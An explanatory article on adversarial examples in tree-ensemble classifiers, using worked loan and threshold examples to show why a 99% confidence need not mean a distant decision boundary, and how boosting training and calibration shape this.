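# Why confident boosted-tree models can be fooled by tiny changes to images and tables

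## Tree ensembles, their confidence and adversarial examples

Gradient-boosted trees and random forests are machine-learning models that combine the outputs of many small decision trees. People use these "tree ensembles" mostly on tables, where each row of numbers describes one case, such as a loan application or a set of laboratory measurements. They also work on images if each pixel's brightness is treated as a column. Newer methods have not displaced them. *OmniTabBench* (2026) compared boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models (large networks pretrained for reuse on new tables) across 3,030 tabular datasets and found that no family of models was best everywhere.

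A tree ensemble that sorts inputs into classes also gives a probability for each class, and those probabilities can behave strangely. A model may assign 99% to the correct class. Someone then moves a few of the input's values slightly, and the model assigns 99% to the wrong class. One would expect a model in unfamiliar territory to drift towards 50%, and sometimes it does not. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, ran into this on a speech dataset with five values per sound. Average confidence was about 99% on ordinary test inputs, and a little higher than that on altered inputs that fooled the model. (They had allowed changes several times larger than the typical minimum needed to fool it.)

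Gradient boosting was the most common model type in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), at 32% of the AI uses that firms reported. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) found that a sample of 13 European banks relied mainly on tree-based models for both credit scoring and fraud detection. Exact measurement of tree ensembles' weakness to small input changes began with *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016), which presented a search guaranteed to find the smallest change that alters an ensemble's prediction.

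### Trees, boosting and forests

A decision tree takes a list of feature values as input and routes it from the root node down to a leaf, which holds the tree's output. Each node along the way compares one feature with a fixed threshold. The input goes left if the value is below the threshold and right otherwise. How far the value is from the threshold makes no difference. At a node with an income threshold of 60,000 euros, applicants earning 61,000 and 95,000 go the same way, while applicants earning 59,999 and 60,001 go different ways.

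A single small tree is usually a poor predictor. Boosting builds a better one by training trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain in the sum of the earlier ones. Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, the paper behind a widely used implementation, write the model's output as a plain sum:

$$F(x) = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x)$$

Here $K$ is the number of trees and $f_k(x)$ is the value in the leaf that input $x$ reaches in tree $k$. Leaf values can be positive or negative. The total $F(x)$ is the score. With two classes, the model predicts the positive class if the score is above zero and the negative class if it is below zero. Implementations usually add a constant starting value to the sum, as *Ensembles*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, explains. The example below sets this constant to zero, which changes nothing important here.

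To get a probability for the positive class, the model passes the score through the logistic function:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-F)}$$

A score of 0 gives 50%. A score of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, 4.6 gives 99% and 6.9 gives 99.9%. Every extra 2.3 points of score multiply the odds by ten, so a model needs a fairly modest total to look nearly certain. For a negative score the predicted class is the other one, and its probability is $1 - p$: a score of −4.6 means 99% confidence in the negative class. "Confidence" always means the probability of whichever class the model predicts. (With more than two classes, boosting keeps one sum of trees per class and turns the set of scores into probabilities that add up to 1.)

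A small invented model shows the arithmetic. It predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, the positive class, or default. It has four features, each rescaled so that 0 stands for the lowest value in the training data and 1 for the highest. The applicant has income 0.62, debt 0.30, time at current address 0.45 and recent credit checks 0.20. The model has three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −1.6 if income is below 0.60. Otherwise it gives +1.7 if debt is below 0.50, and −0.4 if not.
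- Tree 2 gives −1.5 if debt is 0.33 or more. Otherwise it gives +1.5 if credit checks are below 0.50, and −0.2 if not.
- Tree 3 gives −1.5 if time at address is below 0.44. Otherwise it gives −0.3 if income is below 0.25, and +1.4 if not.

In tree 1, the applicant's income of 0.62 is above the threshold and the debt of 0.30 is below 0.50, so the input reaches the +1.7 leaf. In tree 2, the debt is below 0.33 and the credit checks are below 0.50, which gives +1.5. In tree 3, the time at address is just long enough and the income is well above 0.25, which gives +1.4. The score is 1.7 + 1.5 + 1.4 = 4.6, and the model predicts repayment with 99% confidence.

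A random forest computes its probability differently. Each tree trains separately on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, and usually considers only a random subset of the features at each node. According to scikit-learn's reference page *sklearn.ensemble.RandomForestClassifier*, a tree's probability for a class is the fraction of training cases in the leaf that belong to that class, and the forest averages these fractions over all its trees. Suppose a forest has three trees, and the applicant reaches leaves in which 97 of 100, 40 of 40 and 25 of 25 training applicants repaid. The forest's probability of repayment is the average of 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00, which is 0.99. In Leo Breiman's original forest, each tree instead cast one vote for a class, and the forest predicted the class with the most votes.

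Averaging limits the effect of any one tree. In a forest of 100 trees, moving an input to a different leaf in one tree can change the probability by at most one percentage point. Boosting has no such fixed limit, because a leaf's effect depends on the size of the value assigned to it during training.

For most purposes, though, random forests and boosted trees are the same kind of model. XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains that they differ in how they are trained, and that software that can evaluate one can evaluate the other. Subtracting one half from a forest's average gives a sum of leaf values whose sign determines the class, as in a boosted model. Kantchelian and colleagues could therefore analyse both with one method.

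### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an altered copy of an input that meets three conditions. Devos and colleagues state them as follows, for an original $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$:

1. The difference between $\tilde{x}$ and $x$ is small, under some stated measure of size.
2. The model classifies $x$ correctly.
3. The model predicts a different class for $\tilde{x}$.

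Suppose the loan applicant from the earlier example did repay, so the second condition holds. If we lower the income from 0.62 to 0.59, raise the debt from 0.30 to 0.34, shorten the time at address from 0.45 to 0.43, and leave the credit checks alone, tree 1 gives −1.6 because the income is now below 0.60. Trees 2 and 3 each give −1.5. The score is −4.6, and the model predicts default with 99% confidence. The largest change is 0.04, so if that counts as small, the altered application is an adversarial example.

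The example deliberately places all three thresholds close to the applicant's values. We need measurements to tell whether trained models have enough thresholds this close to real inputs for tiny changes to fool them.

A small change can lower the model's confidence without producing an adversarial example. If only the debt rises, from 0.30 to 0.39, tree 2's output switches to −1.5 and the other two trees' outputs stay the same. The score falls to 1.6 and the confidence to 83%, but the model still predicts repayment, so the third condition fails.

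The second condition excludes ordinary mistakes. If the model had already misclassified the applicant, a different prediction for a nearby copy might well be a correction. Some researchers drop this condition and count any small change that alters the prediction. Devos and colleagues call that version "prediction-change" and mention it as closely related to their own.

None of the three conditions refers to the true class of the altered copy, so calling the new prediction wrong assumes that the change has not altered the true label. This is usually easy to accept for images, since a person can see that an altered 4 is still a 4. It can be harder to accept for tables, because there may be no real applicant with exactly the altered income and debt whose repayment could be checked.

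The assumption that a tiny change in the input leaves the right answer unchanged is sometimes false. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a university that admits only students with grades above a cut-off. Two students' grades can be arbitrarily close but on opposite sides of it, so the right answer differs between them. A model that treats these students differently is correct, even though a tiny change in the input changes its prediction.

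They propose separating such cases from real faults by looking for a prediction that changes and then changes back. If a student with 8.6 is rejected, one with 8.65 accepted and one with 8.7 rejected again, no cut-off explains it. Chandra and colleagues call this a glitch, and they found one in an XGBoost model that they had trained to judge whether a breast lump is malignant. One feature in that model measures concave points in the outlines of cells, and more of them usually means a higher likelihood of cancer. With all other features fixed at certain values, a tiny increase in this feature made the predicted likelihood drop sharply, and a further tiny increase sent it back up. Three oncologists confirmed that this was an anomaly. This test is stricter than the three conditions above, and it will miss many adversarial examples, because most definitions do not require the prediction to return.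 But when the test does find a glitch, it is hard to believe that the true answer changed along with the prediction.

### Measuring the size of a change

Whether a change is small depends on how it is measured. Kantchelian and colleagues used four measures, called norms, which are still the usual ones. The table applies them to the two changes above, the first of which changed three of the applicant's features and the second only the debt.

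| Measure | How to compute it | Income −0.03, debt +0.04, address −0.02 | Debt +0.09 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features changed ($L_0$) | Count the features that differ | 3 | 1 |
| Sum of changes ($L_1$) | Add up the changes, ignoring signs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Euclidean length ($L_2$) | Square the changes, add them, take the square root | 0.054 | 0.09 |
| Largest change ($L_\infty$) | Take the biggest single change, ignoring signs | 0.04 | 0.09 |

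Which change is smaller depends on how size is measured. Moving the debt alone is smaller by the number of features changed, the two are equal by the sum of the changes, and the three-feature version is smaller by Euclidean length or largest change. The smallest change that fools the model therefore depends on the measure too, and a figure for it is close to useless unless the measure is given.

The choice of norm also affects what a search finds. $L_0$ counts how many features change and ignores how far each one moves, so the search tends to change only a few features and may move them a long way. $L_1$ also tends to limit the change to a few features, but it counts the distance each one moves. $L_2$ tends to spread the change over more features in smaller amounts. $L_\infty$ allows the widest spread because it measures only the largest change to any single feature. Once one feature has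 moved by 0.04, every other feature can move by up to 0.04 without increasing the measured size of the change. In a 28-by-28-pixel image, all 784 pixels can shift by 0.04 and the size is still 0.04.

Kantchelian and colleagues treat the distance measure as the effort an attacker must make, such as how much a spammer must rewrite a message to get past a filter. The right measure therefore depends on the attacker's situation, and some features may be harder to change than others. Their method allows for this under $L_0$ by giving each feature its own weight. The choice of measure matters much less for features that can only be 0 or 1. Any change to such a feature has size 1, so $L_1$ and $L_2$ rank changes by the number of features changed, as unweighted $L_0$ does, and $L_\infty$ equals 1 for every change.

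Three of the four measures make sense only if the features share a scale. Suppose the incomes in the training data run from 20,000 to 120,000 euros, the debts from 0 to 50,000 euros and the times at an address from 0 to 20 years. In raw units the applicant's income fell by 3,000, the debt rose by 2,000 and the time at address fell by 0.4. The largest-change norm would be 3,000, and the five months' difference in address would count for practically nothing. Researchers therefore rescale each feature before they measure:

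$$x_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

where the minimum and maximum are that feature's lowest and highest values in the data. Every feature then runs from 0 to 1, and a change of 0.04 means 4% of the feature's range wherever it occurs. Devos and colleagues rescaled all eight of their datasets in this way, so that equal changes to different features would be comparable. For an image whose pixels have brightness levels from 0 to 255, one level is about 0.004 on the new scale, and 0.04 is about ten levels. The rescaling does not weaken or strengthen the trees themselves, since the thresholds can move along with the values.

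The resulting unit is somewhat arbitrary because it depends on the most extreme values in the data. If one applicant in the loan table earned 5 million euros a year, the range of incomes would be nearly 5 million euros, and an income change of 0.03 would mean about 150,000 euros.

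## Why high confidence does not mean a distant decision boundary

A tree ensemble can put 99% on the correct class even when the input is very close to the decision boundary, the border at which the prediction changes. The score behind the 99% and the distance to the boundary are separate quantities, and either can be large while the other is small. High confidence is therefore not a reliable sign that the prediction will survive a small change to the input.

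### Score margin and boundary distance

Let $y$ be +1 for an input that truly belongs to the positive class and −1 for one that belongs to the negative class. The score margin is

$$m(x) = y\,F(x)$$

A positive margin means the prediction is right. The logistic function turns the margin into the confidence, so the confidence is the margin on a different scale.

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the margin negative:

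$$d(x) = \min \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad y\,F(x+\delta) < 0$$

Here $\delta$ is the list of changes to the features, $\|\delta\|$ is its size under the chosen norm, and every feature has to stay between 0 and 1. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) sets up the same problem but also counts a score of exactly zero as a success. The minimum may not exist. A node with threshold 0.60 sends 0.60 itself to the right, so an input coming from above has to go below 0.60 to switch sides, and there is no largest value below 0.60. The distance is therefore the limiting value of $\|\delta\|$. Kantchelian and colleagues handled this by making their program step past such thresholds by 0.0001.

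The loan applicant from the earlier example has a margin of 4.6. The time at address is 0.01 from its threshold, the income 0.02 and the debt 0.03. Crossing the address threshold alone leaves a score of 1.7. Crossing the income threshold as well brings it to −1.6, so the boundary distance under the largest-change norm is 0.02.

Doubling every leaf value in that model raises the margin to 9.2 and the confidence to 99.99%, but the boundary does not move because the sign of the score stays the same for every possible applicant. The boundary can also move without changing the applicant's confidence. With the original leaf values, lowering the first income threshold and the address threshold by 0.2 and raising tree 2's debt threshold by 0.2 keeps the confidence at 99% but changes the boundary distance to 0.21.

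Trained models can differ in the same way. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the decision boundaries of normally trained ensembles next to those of ensembles trained with their own robust method. Although both kinds classified every training point correctly, the normal models' boundaries ran very close to some of the points, while the robust models' boundaries stayed well away from them.

The literature calls the score margin the "functional margin" and the boundary distance the "geometric margin", which can cause confusion. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that older work on "robust boosting" was about large functional margins or tolerance of outliers, not adversarial changes. Researchers credit large margins with helping boosted models generalise to new data. But *Building Robust Ensembles via Margin Boosting* (2022) argues that resisting an attacker requires a large margin at every altered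 point the attacker could reach, as well as at the data points themselves.

### What a limit on steepness would guarantee

Before anyone can infer distance from confidence, something has to connect the two. For many models the connection is a limit on how steeply the score can change. Suppose there is a number $L$ such that, for any two inputs,

$$|F(x) - F(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

A function with this property is Lipschitz continuous, and the smallest $L$ that works is its Lipschitz constant. A change of size $d$ can move the score by at most $L d$. To flip the prediction, the score has to lose its whole margin, so $L d$ must be at least $m$, and therefore

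$$d(x) \ge \frac{m(x)}{L}$$

With a log-odds margin of 5 (about 99% confidence) and a Lipschitz constant $L$ of 10, the decision boundary is at least 0.5 away. With an $L$ of 1,000, it is only guaranteed to be at least 0.005 away. So even for a smooth model, one cannot infer from 99% confidence that the boundary is far away without knowing $L$.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives this kind of bound from Lipschitz continuity alone, and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) presents it as a basic guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) give a sharper version in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*. It uses only the steepness near the input, because steepness farther away cannot affect a small change. In their experiments, the local steepness bounds were up to eight times smaller than those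 from global constants, which makes the guaranteed distance correspondingly larger. For a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the features, their bound gives the exact distance to the boundary.

Tree ensembles have no finite Lipschitz constant $L$. In the loan model, Tree 1's output falls by 3.3 between incomes of 0.60 and 0.5999, a rate of 33,000 per unit. Between 0.60 and 0.599999, the rate is 3.3 million. Any proposed $L$ fails for two inputs close enough together on opposite sides of a threshold. Ordinary feed-forward neural networks do not have such jumps, as Chandra and colleagues note. The jumps also make it harder to prove things about trees. The convergence proof in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) requires Lipschitz continuity, so the paper replaces the trees with a continuous substitute.

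A tree ensemble's score is constant between thresholds, so its slope at a typical input is zero. Using zero as $L$ in the formula would wrongly give an infinite safe distance. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem rules this out by requiring a continuously differentiable score. Flat regions can also hinder attacks that rely on slopes. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost models on security data and found that ZOO, an attack that estimates slopes by comparing nearby outputs, hardly fooled them, while random search guided by the models' scores was highly effective. The paper attributes this to the flat pieces and jumps of the leaf structure.

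The distance from a point to the decision boundary depends on where the trees place their thresholds. Jumps in the model's output remove the guarantee that a confident prediction is far from the boundary, but they don't imply that it is close. For example, if a single tree splits at 0.5 and all the data lie at 0.1 or 0.9, the output jumps abruptly at the split, yet every point is 0.4 from the boundary. Hein and Andriushchenko remark that an ideal robust classifier would itself be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between classes.

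High confidence in a tree ensemble guarantees that a minimum number of trees must change their output before the prediction flips. If the score is $m$ above the decision threshold and no tree can lower it by more than $J$, more than $m/J$ trees must change. For example, a random forest of 100 trees at 99% confidence needs at least 50 of them to change leaf. But the thresholds of those 50 trees can be so close together that a tiny change to the input crosses all of them.

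### A hundred thresholds on one feature

Suppose a boosted model has 100 trees, each with a single split on the same feature. The thresholds run from 0.5000 to 0.5099 in steps of 0.0001. Each tree adds 0.05 to the score if the feature is at or above its threshold and subtracts 0.05 otherwise. A positive-class input at 0.52 is above all 100 thresholds, so its score is 100 × 0.05 = 5 and the model's confidence is 99.3%.

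Every threshold that the input crosses on the way down costs 0.1, because one tree goes from +0.05 to −0.05.

| Move down from 0.52 | Trees switched | Score | Probability of the original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0100 | 0 | +5.0 | 99.3% |
| just over 0.0125 | 25 | +2.5 | 92.4% |
| just over 0.0151 | 51 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| just over 0.0200 | 100 | −5.0 | 0.7% |

The boundary distance is 0.0151, about 1.5% of the feature's range. The confidence stays at 99.3% for changes up to 0.0100, so someone who tried a few smaller changes would see no drop. The score then falls by 10 points within a strip about 0.01 wide. The model is close to undecided at the boundary, but a change a third larger than the boundary distance makes it 99.3% confident in the wrong class.

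An input at 0.90 reaches the same leaf in every tree and so gets exactly the same score, but its boundary distance is 0.3951, about 26 times as large. Because the model's output is identical for the two inputs, no function of that output can identify which one is closer to the boundary. That requires comparing the inputs themselves with the trees' thresholds.

### Fifty features with one threshold each

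The hundred trees above all depend on one feature, so changing that feature switches them all. A small change can also flip a confident prediction when no single feature has much influence. For example, a model might have 50 features and 50 one-split trees, one tree per feature, with leaf values of +0.1 and −0.1. If a positive-class input is on the favourable side of every threshold, at a distance of 0.01 from each, the score is again +5 and the confidence is 99.3%.

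Moving a single feature, even across its entire range, switches only one tree and lowers the score by 0.2, to 4.8, which still gives 99.2% confidence. An engineer who tested the model one feature at a time would conclude that it was very stable. But if all 50 features shift by slightly more than 0.01 in the unfavourable direction, all 50 trees switch and the score drops from +5 to −5.

Changing 26 of the 50 features by 0.01 each is enough to flip the prediction. The distance to the decision boundary is 0.01 under the largest-change norm, about 0.051 under the Euclidean norm, and 0.26 under the sum of changes. The input looks most fragile under the largest-change norm because that norm measures only the largest single change, regardless of how many features change.

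In a model built from one-split trees, each tree depends on only one feature. If each feature may move by at most $\varepsilon$, an attacker can therefore find the worst movement for each feature separately, and Andriushchenko and Hein show that the lowest reachable score is the sum of the separate results. With deeper trees, adding up each tree's worst reachable leaf can give a score lower than any allowed input can reach, because one tree's worst leaf may require a debt above 0.5 and another's a debt below 0.2. If the sum is still positive, the prediction is safe, but if it is negative, a successful attack may or may not exist. Finding the exact answer can be very hard. Kantchelian and colleagues proved that, for tree ensembles in general, even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

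Adding features can bring the decision boundary closer without changing the confidence. Suppose the thresholds of the 50 favourable trees lie at evenly spaced distances from the input, from 0.002 up to 0.1. The attacker must switch the 26 nearest trees, so the boundary distance is 0.052. Now suppose the model has 500 features, with 275 trees favouring the correct class and 225 opposing it. The score is (275 − 225) × 0.1 = +5, so the confidence is still 99.3%. Each switch still lowers the score by 0.2, so the attacker still needs 26 switches, but can now choose them from 275 favourable trees. If those trees' thresholds are also evenly spaced up to 0.1, the boundary distance falls to about 0.009.

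### The dispute over local linearity

The 50-feature example closely resembles a well-known explanation of adversarial examples in neural networks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that networks are fragile because they are too linear. Early speculation had blamed nearly the opposite, the extreme non-linearity of deep networks.

Their argument starts with a linear model, whose score is $w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n$. Shift every feature by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction lowers the score. The total fall is

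$$\varepsilon \times n \times \bar{w}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $\bar{w}$ is the average size of a weight, ignoring signs. With 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.5 and a shift of 0.02, the score falls by 7.8, although no pixel has changed by more than 0.02. Goodfellow and colleagues then argued that deep networks behave similarly around any given input, because designers choose near-linear components that are easy to train.

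"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" showed that one step in the direction suggested by the local slope was often enough to cause an error. With pixel changes of 0.25, a network trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, which is visible, but the paper justified it because these images are almost purely black and white. Averaging did not help much, as an ensemble of twelve networks still misclassified 91.1% of the images when the changes targeted the whole ensemble. The paper also suggested that more non-linear models could resist, such as the RBF network, which responds strongly only near particular points. The RBF network also made many errors, but its average confidence in them was 1.2%.

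Kantchelian and colleagues base their reply on the non-linearity of boosted trees. They compared seven models trained to distinguish handwritten 2s from 6s. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool under all four norms, despite what they call the trees' "extreme non-linearity".

I think this result does less damage to the linear explanation than it may seem, if the explanation is only that linearity is *sufficient* for adversarial examples. A non-linear model with the same weakness does not contradict that. The result does count against the further idea that non-linearity protects a model, but the same experiment also gives that idea some support, because the hardest model to fool, an RBF support vector machine, was also non-linear. Since non-linear models were both the easiest and the hardest to fool, knowing only that a model is non-linear is little help in predicting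 how easily it can be fooled. The comparison is slightly weaker because Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact smallest changes for the trees but used approximate searches, which can only overestimate the distance, for the neural network and the RBF machine. However, a model made of many linear pieces, for which they did compute exact answers, scored about the same as the network.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the arithmetic because adding features normally increases the original score as well as the effect of the perturbation. If both grow at the same rate, the extra features don't make the classifier easier to fool. Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave more than 50 times as many features. The typical change per pixel needed to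 fool a linear classifier on 99% of the test digits was about 0.16 at both sizes.

The objection holds if every feature added to the 50-feature tree model favours the correct class. With 500 such features, each 0.01 from its threshold, the score is +50 and the attacker has to switch 251 trees, but the boundary distance is still 0.01. The number of features does matter when their evidence partly cancels out, as in the model with 275 trees in favour and 225 against, where the score stayed at +5 while the number of thresholds within the attacker's reach grew.

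For neural networks themselves, the evidence for the linear explanation is mixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's output bends along a straight line through the input space, and found significantly more bends in the attack direction than in random ones. It concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. However, *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that some trained networks do become approximately linear and that this leads to adversarial examples, though only for a specially constructed data distribution. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists local linearity as one of several proposed mechanisms and adds another. It found that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions,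 compared with roughly 20 for natural images of the class. Because the region of confident images fills so much of the space, it is bound to pass close to almost any image.

The 50-feature example partly reconciles the two sides. Both the linear model and the tree ensemble add up many small contributions, so an attacker who can nudge every feature can combine many small effects. That part of the 2014 argument requires contributions to add across features, but it doesn't require each contribution to change linearly. However, each nudge affects the two models differently. In a linear counterpart of the example, each feature's contribution would fall steadily by 0.2 for every 0.01 moved. Shifting every feature by 0.005 would therefore lower the linear model's score from +5 to 0, while the tree model's score would still be +5.

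The two models also respond differently when every feature moves up or down at random by slightly more than 0.01. In the linear model, the favourable moves cancel the unfavourable ones, and the prediction flips about once in 6,500 tries. In the tree model, an unfavourable move reduces the margin by 0.2 and a favourable one doesn't increase it, so the prediction flips about 44% of the time.

Small changes adding up across features also cannot explain everything that Kantchelian and colleagues found. The trees ranked last in robustness even when changes were measured by the number of pixels altered, and spreading a change thinly over the image is the worst possible strategy under that measure. The model with a hundred thresholds on one feature is a better guide to that result, because altering a single value can change the output of every tree that uses it.

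## How training produces high confidence and nearby thresholds

The models in the examples above have hand-picked leaf values and thresholds. Training sets these with two separate calculations. The leaf-value calculation raises confidence wherever the training examples in a leaf agree. The split calculation, which sets the thresholds, does not depend on how close the examples lie to them.

### How boosting raises the score

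XGBoost and similar software usually train a two-class model to reduce the log loss, which for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the true class. A probability of 99% on the true class gives a loss of 0.01, 50% gives 0.69 and 1% gives 4.6. The loss never reaches zero, so making a correct prediction more confident always reduces it further.

Write the label $y_i$ of example $i$ as 1 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class, and let $p_i$ be the model's current probability of the positive class. A new tree adds the same value $w$ to the score of every example in a leaf. For small $w$, the log loss of one example changes by about

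$$(p_i - y_i)\,w + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,w^2$$

XGBoost sums this over the leaf and adds a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ to discourage large leaf values. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, set out this approximation in its general form. (This is a different Chen from the co-author of XGBoost.) The total is lowest at

$$w = \frac{\sum (y_i - p_i)}{\sum p_i(1-p_i) + \lambda}$$

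The numerator is the sum of the residuals, which are the differences between the labels and the current probabilities. Training then multiplies $w$ by a learning rate so that no single tree corrects the whole error.

Suppose a leaf has 100 positive examples and no negative ones, and XGBoost uses its default settings of $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.3. At a starting score of 0, every probability is 0.5. The residuals add up to 50 and the $p(1-p)$ terms to 25, so $w$ is 50/(25 + 1) = 1.92, and the score rises by 0.3 × 1.92 = 0.58. If each later tree puts the same 100 examples together in a leaf, the score keeps rising.

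| Trees so far | Score | Probability | Sum of $p(1-p)$ at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 0.74 | 19.4 |
| 3 | 1.41 | 0.80 | 15.7 |
| 4 | 1.76 | 0.85 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 2.96 | 0.95 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 4.63 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Sixteen trees are enough for 99%, and practical models often have hundreds.

Without $\lambda$, the score's growth would not slow much. The formula for a pure positive leaf reduces to $w = 1/p$, so every tree would add at least 0.3, and after 100 trees the score would be above 30. With $\lambda = 1$, the steps shrink once the sum of $p(1-p)$ is no longer large compared with 1, and after 100 trees the probability would be about 99.96%.

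A minimum leaf weight can stop confidence from rising further. XGBoost rejects a split if the sum of $p(1-p)$ on either side is below a set minimum, which is 1 by default. After sixteen trees, the sum for our 100 examples is 0.95, so no further split can give them a leaf of their own. This limits confidence to about 99% for a group of 100 examples and about 99.9% for 1,000, but the limit is not strict, because later trees can still raise the examples' score as part of a larger leaf.

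Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving. If the training and held-out examples in a region are all positive, more confidence keeps lowering the held-out loss there, so those examples don't trigger early stopping. Early stopping has more effect where the classes overlap, because a wrong answer at 99% confidence has twice the log loss of one at 90%.

Unlike in a pure leaf, the score in a mixed leaf stops changing once the residuals cancel. With 90 positives and 10 negatives, this happens at a probability of 0.9. The score changes again only if a later tree separates the negatives from the positives. Deep trees are good at finding such separations, including ones that exist only by chance in the training data.

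The table would be the same whether the 100 training examples were far from every threshold or very close to one.

### Why forests are usually less sure of themselves

A random forest averages its trees' probabilities, which all lie between 0 and 1, so it can reach 99% only if almost every tree gives a probability close to 1. Suppose an input is certainly positive and 95 of 100 trees give it a probability of 1, but the other five give 0 because they were trained on unrepresentative samples or split on useless features. The forest's probability is then 0.95, and no tree can go above 1 to offset those five. Errors can only lower the average for a certainly positive input and raise it for a certainly negative one, so they leave the forest's probability closer to the middle than it should be.

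Averaging moderates a forest's predictions only if its trees disagree. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that predictions stored in a large public collection often contain exact zeros, for instance from tree ensembles. A forest's probability is exactly zero only when every tree puts the input in a leaf with no positive training examples.

Forests can also be far too confident. Suppose a dataset has one feature and its labels are coin flips. A fully grown tree keeps splitting until each leaf contains only one label. With one feature, it therefore gives each new input the label of the nearest training example in its sample. Sampling with replacement leaves any given example out of about 37% of the trees' samples, so about 63% of the trees have the very nearest example and predict its label. The other trees use farther neighbours, and on average half of them predict the same label. This brings the average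 confidence to about 82%, although the predictions are right only half the time.

In *Random Forest Calibration*, Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025) simulated two overlapping classes and found that forests with scikit-learn's default settings gave probabilities that were too extreme when the overlap was heavy and there were few features. Limiting the growth of the trees helped, but using five times as many trees did not fix the problem. It also faded as the number of features rose from 2 to 20, which they attribute to greater variety among the trees.

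### Why training allows thresholds close to the data

To choose a split, XGBoost compares the possible features and thresholds by their gain, the estimated reduction in loss. The calculation starts with a quantity $q$ for any group of examples:

$$q = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

$G$ is the sum of the residuals in the group, and $H$ is the sum of the $p(1-p)$ terms. The gain compares the examples that go left and right with the whole node:

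$$\text{gain} = \frac{q_{\text{left}} + q_{\text{right}} - q_{\text{node}}}{2} - \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed penalty for each split.

Suppose a node holds five negative and five positive examples, all with a current probability of 0.5. Every residual is +0.5 or −0.5, and every $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If a split separates the classes perfectly, each side has $G^2 = 6.25$ and $H = 1.25$. With $\lambda = 1$, the gain is 2.78 before subtracting the per-split penalty. The gain is the same whether the negatives lie at 0.1 and the positives at 0.9, or the negatives at 0.499 and the positives at 0.501, because feature values affect it only by determining which examples go to each side.

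All thresholds between two neighbouring training values have the same gain, and the midpoint is a common choice. When the gap between the values is wide, the midpoint is far from both. But if 10,000 training values are spread evenly over a feature that ranges from 0 to 1, each gap is about 0.0001, and each midpoint is about 0.00005 from the training values on either side.

Later trees mainly fit the examples that the model still gets wrong. A positive example with a predicted probability of 0.99 has a residual of 0.01, while one at 0.20 has a residual of 0.80 and counts eighty times as much in $G$. If a misclassified example like the second sits among examples of the other class, a split that isolates it can have a high gain, and the threshold has to pass between close neighbours.

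Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem by plotting ten points with two features. A threshold on the second feature classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie close to it. If each point can move within a small square around its original position, an attacker can reduce the accuracy from 0.8 to 0. A threshold on the first feature keeps an accuracy of 0.7 however the points move within these squares. An ordinary split rule selects the threshold with 0.8 accuracy because it scores the points only at their original positions.

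The ten points were drawn to make the contrast as sharp as possible, and real data will rarely offer such a clear choice. But they show that the choice of feature can matter as much as the position of the threshold. The two classes are close together along the second feature, so no other threshold on it would have helped much. Chen and colleagues later change the split rule to account for possible movements of the points.

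The overall training loss does not correct for this either. Andriushchenko and Hein write it as a function of the label times the score, which is the score margin, not the distance to the boundary. Once every training example has a large margin, the loss is close to zero, even if a small change would move some of them across many thresholds. Ordinary training neither rewards nor penalizes thresholds near the data, so their distance depends largely on how the data happen to be spaced.

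### Are the probabilities too high?

A model's 99% confidence in a prediction near a boundary may be too high. The usual standard for judging predicted probabilities is calibration. Among all the inputs to which a calibrated two-class model gives a probability of 0.8 for the positive class, about 80% belong to that class (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026, *CalArena*). A model is overconfident if its predictions are right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident if they are right more often.

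*Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana, 2012; first presented in 2005) found that boosting can produce both underconfident and overconfident probabilities. The paper studied AdaBoost, an older form of boosting in which each tree casts a weighted vote, on eight two-class problems. With the weighted share of votes as the probability, more rounds of boosting made predictions underconfident by pushing them away from 0 and 1. With a logistic function applied to the score instead, models made of full-sized trees gave overconfident probabilities, pushed towards 0 and 1.

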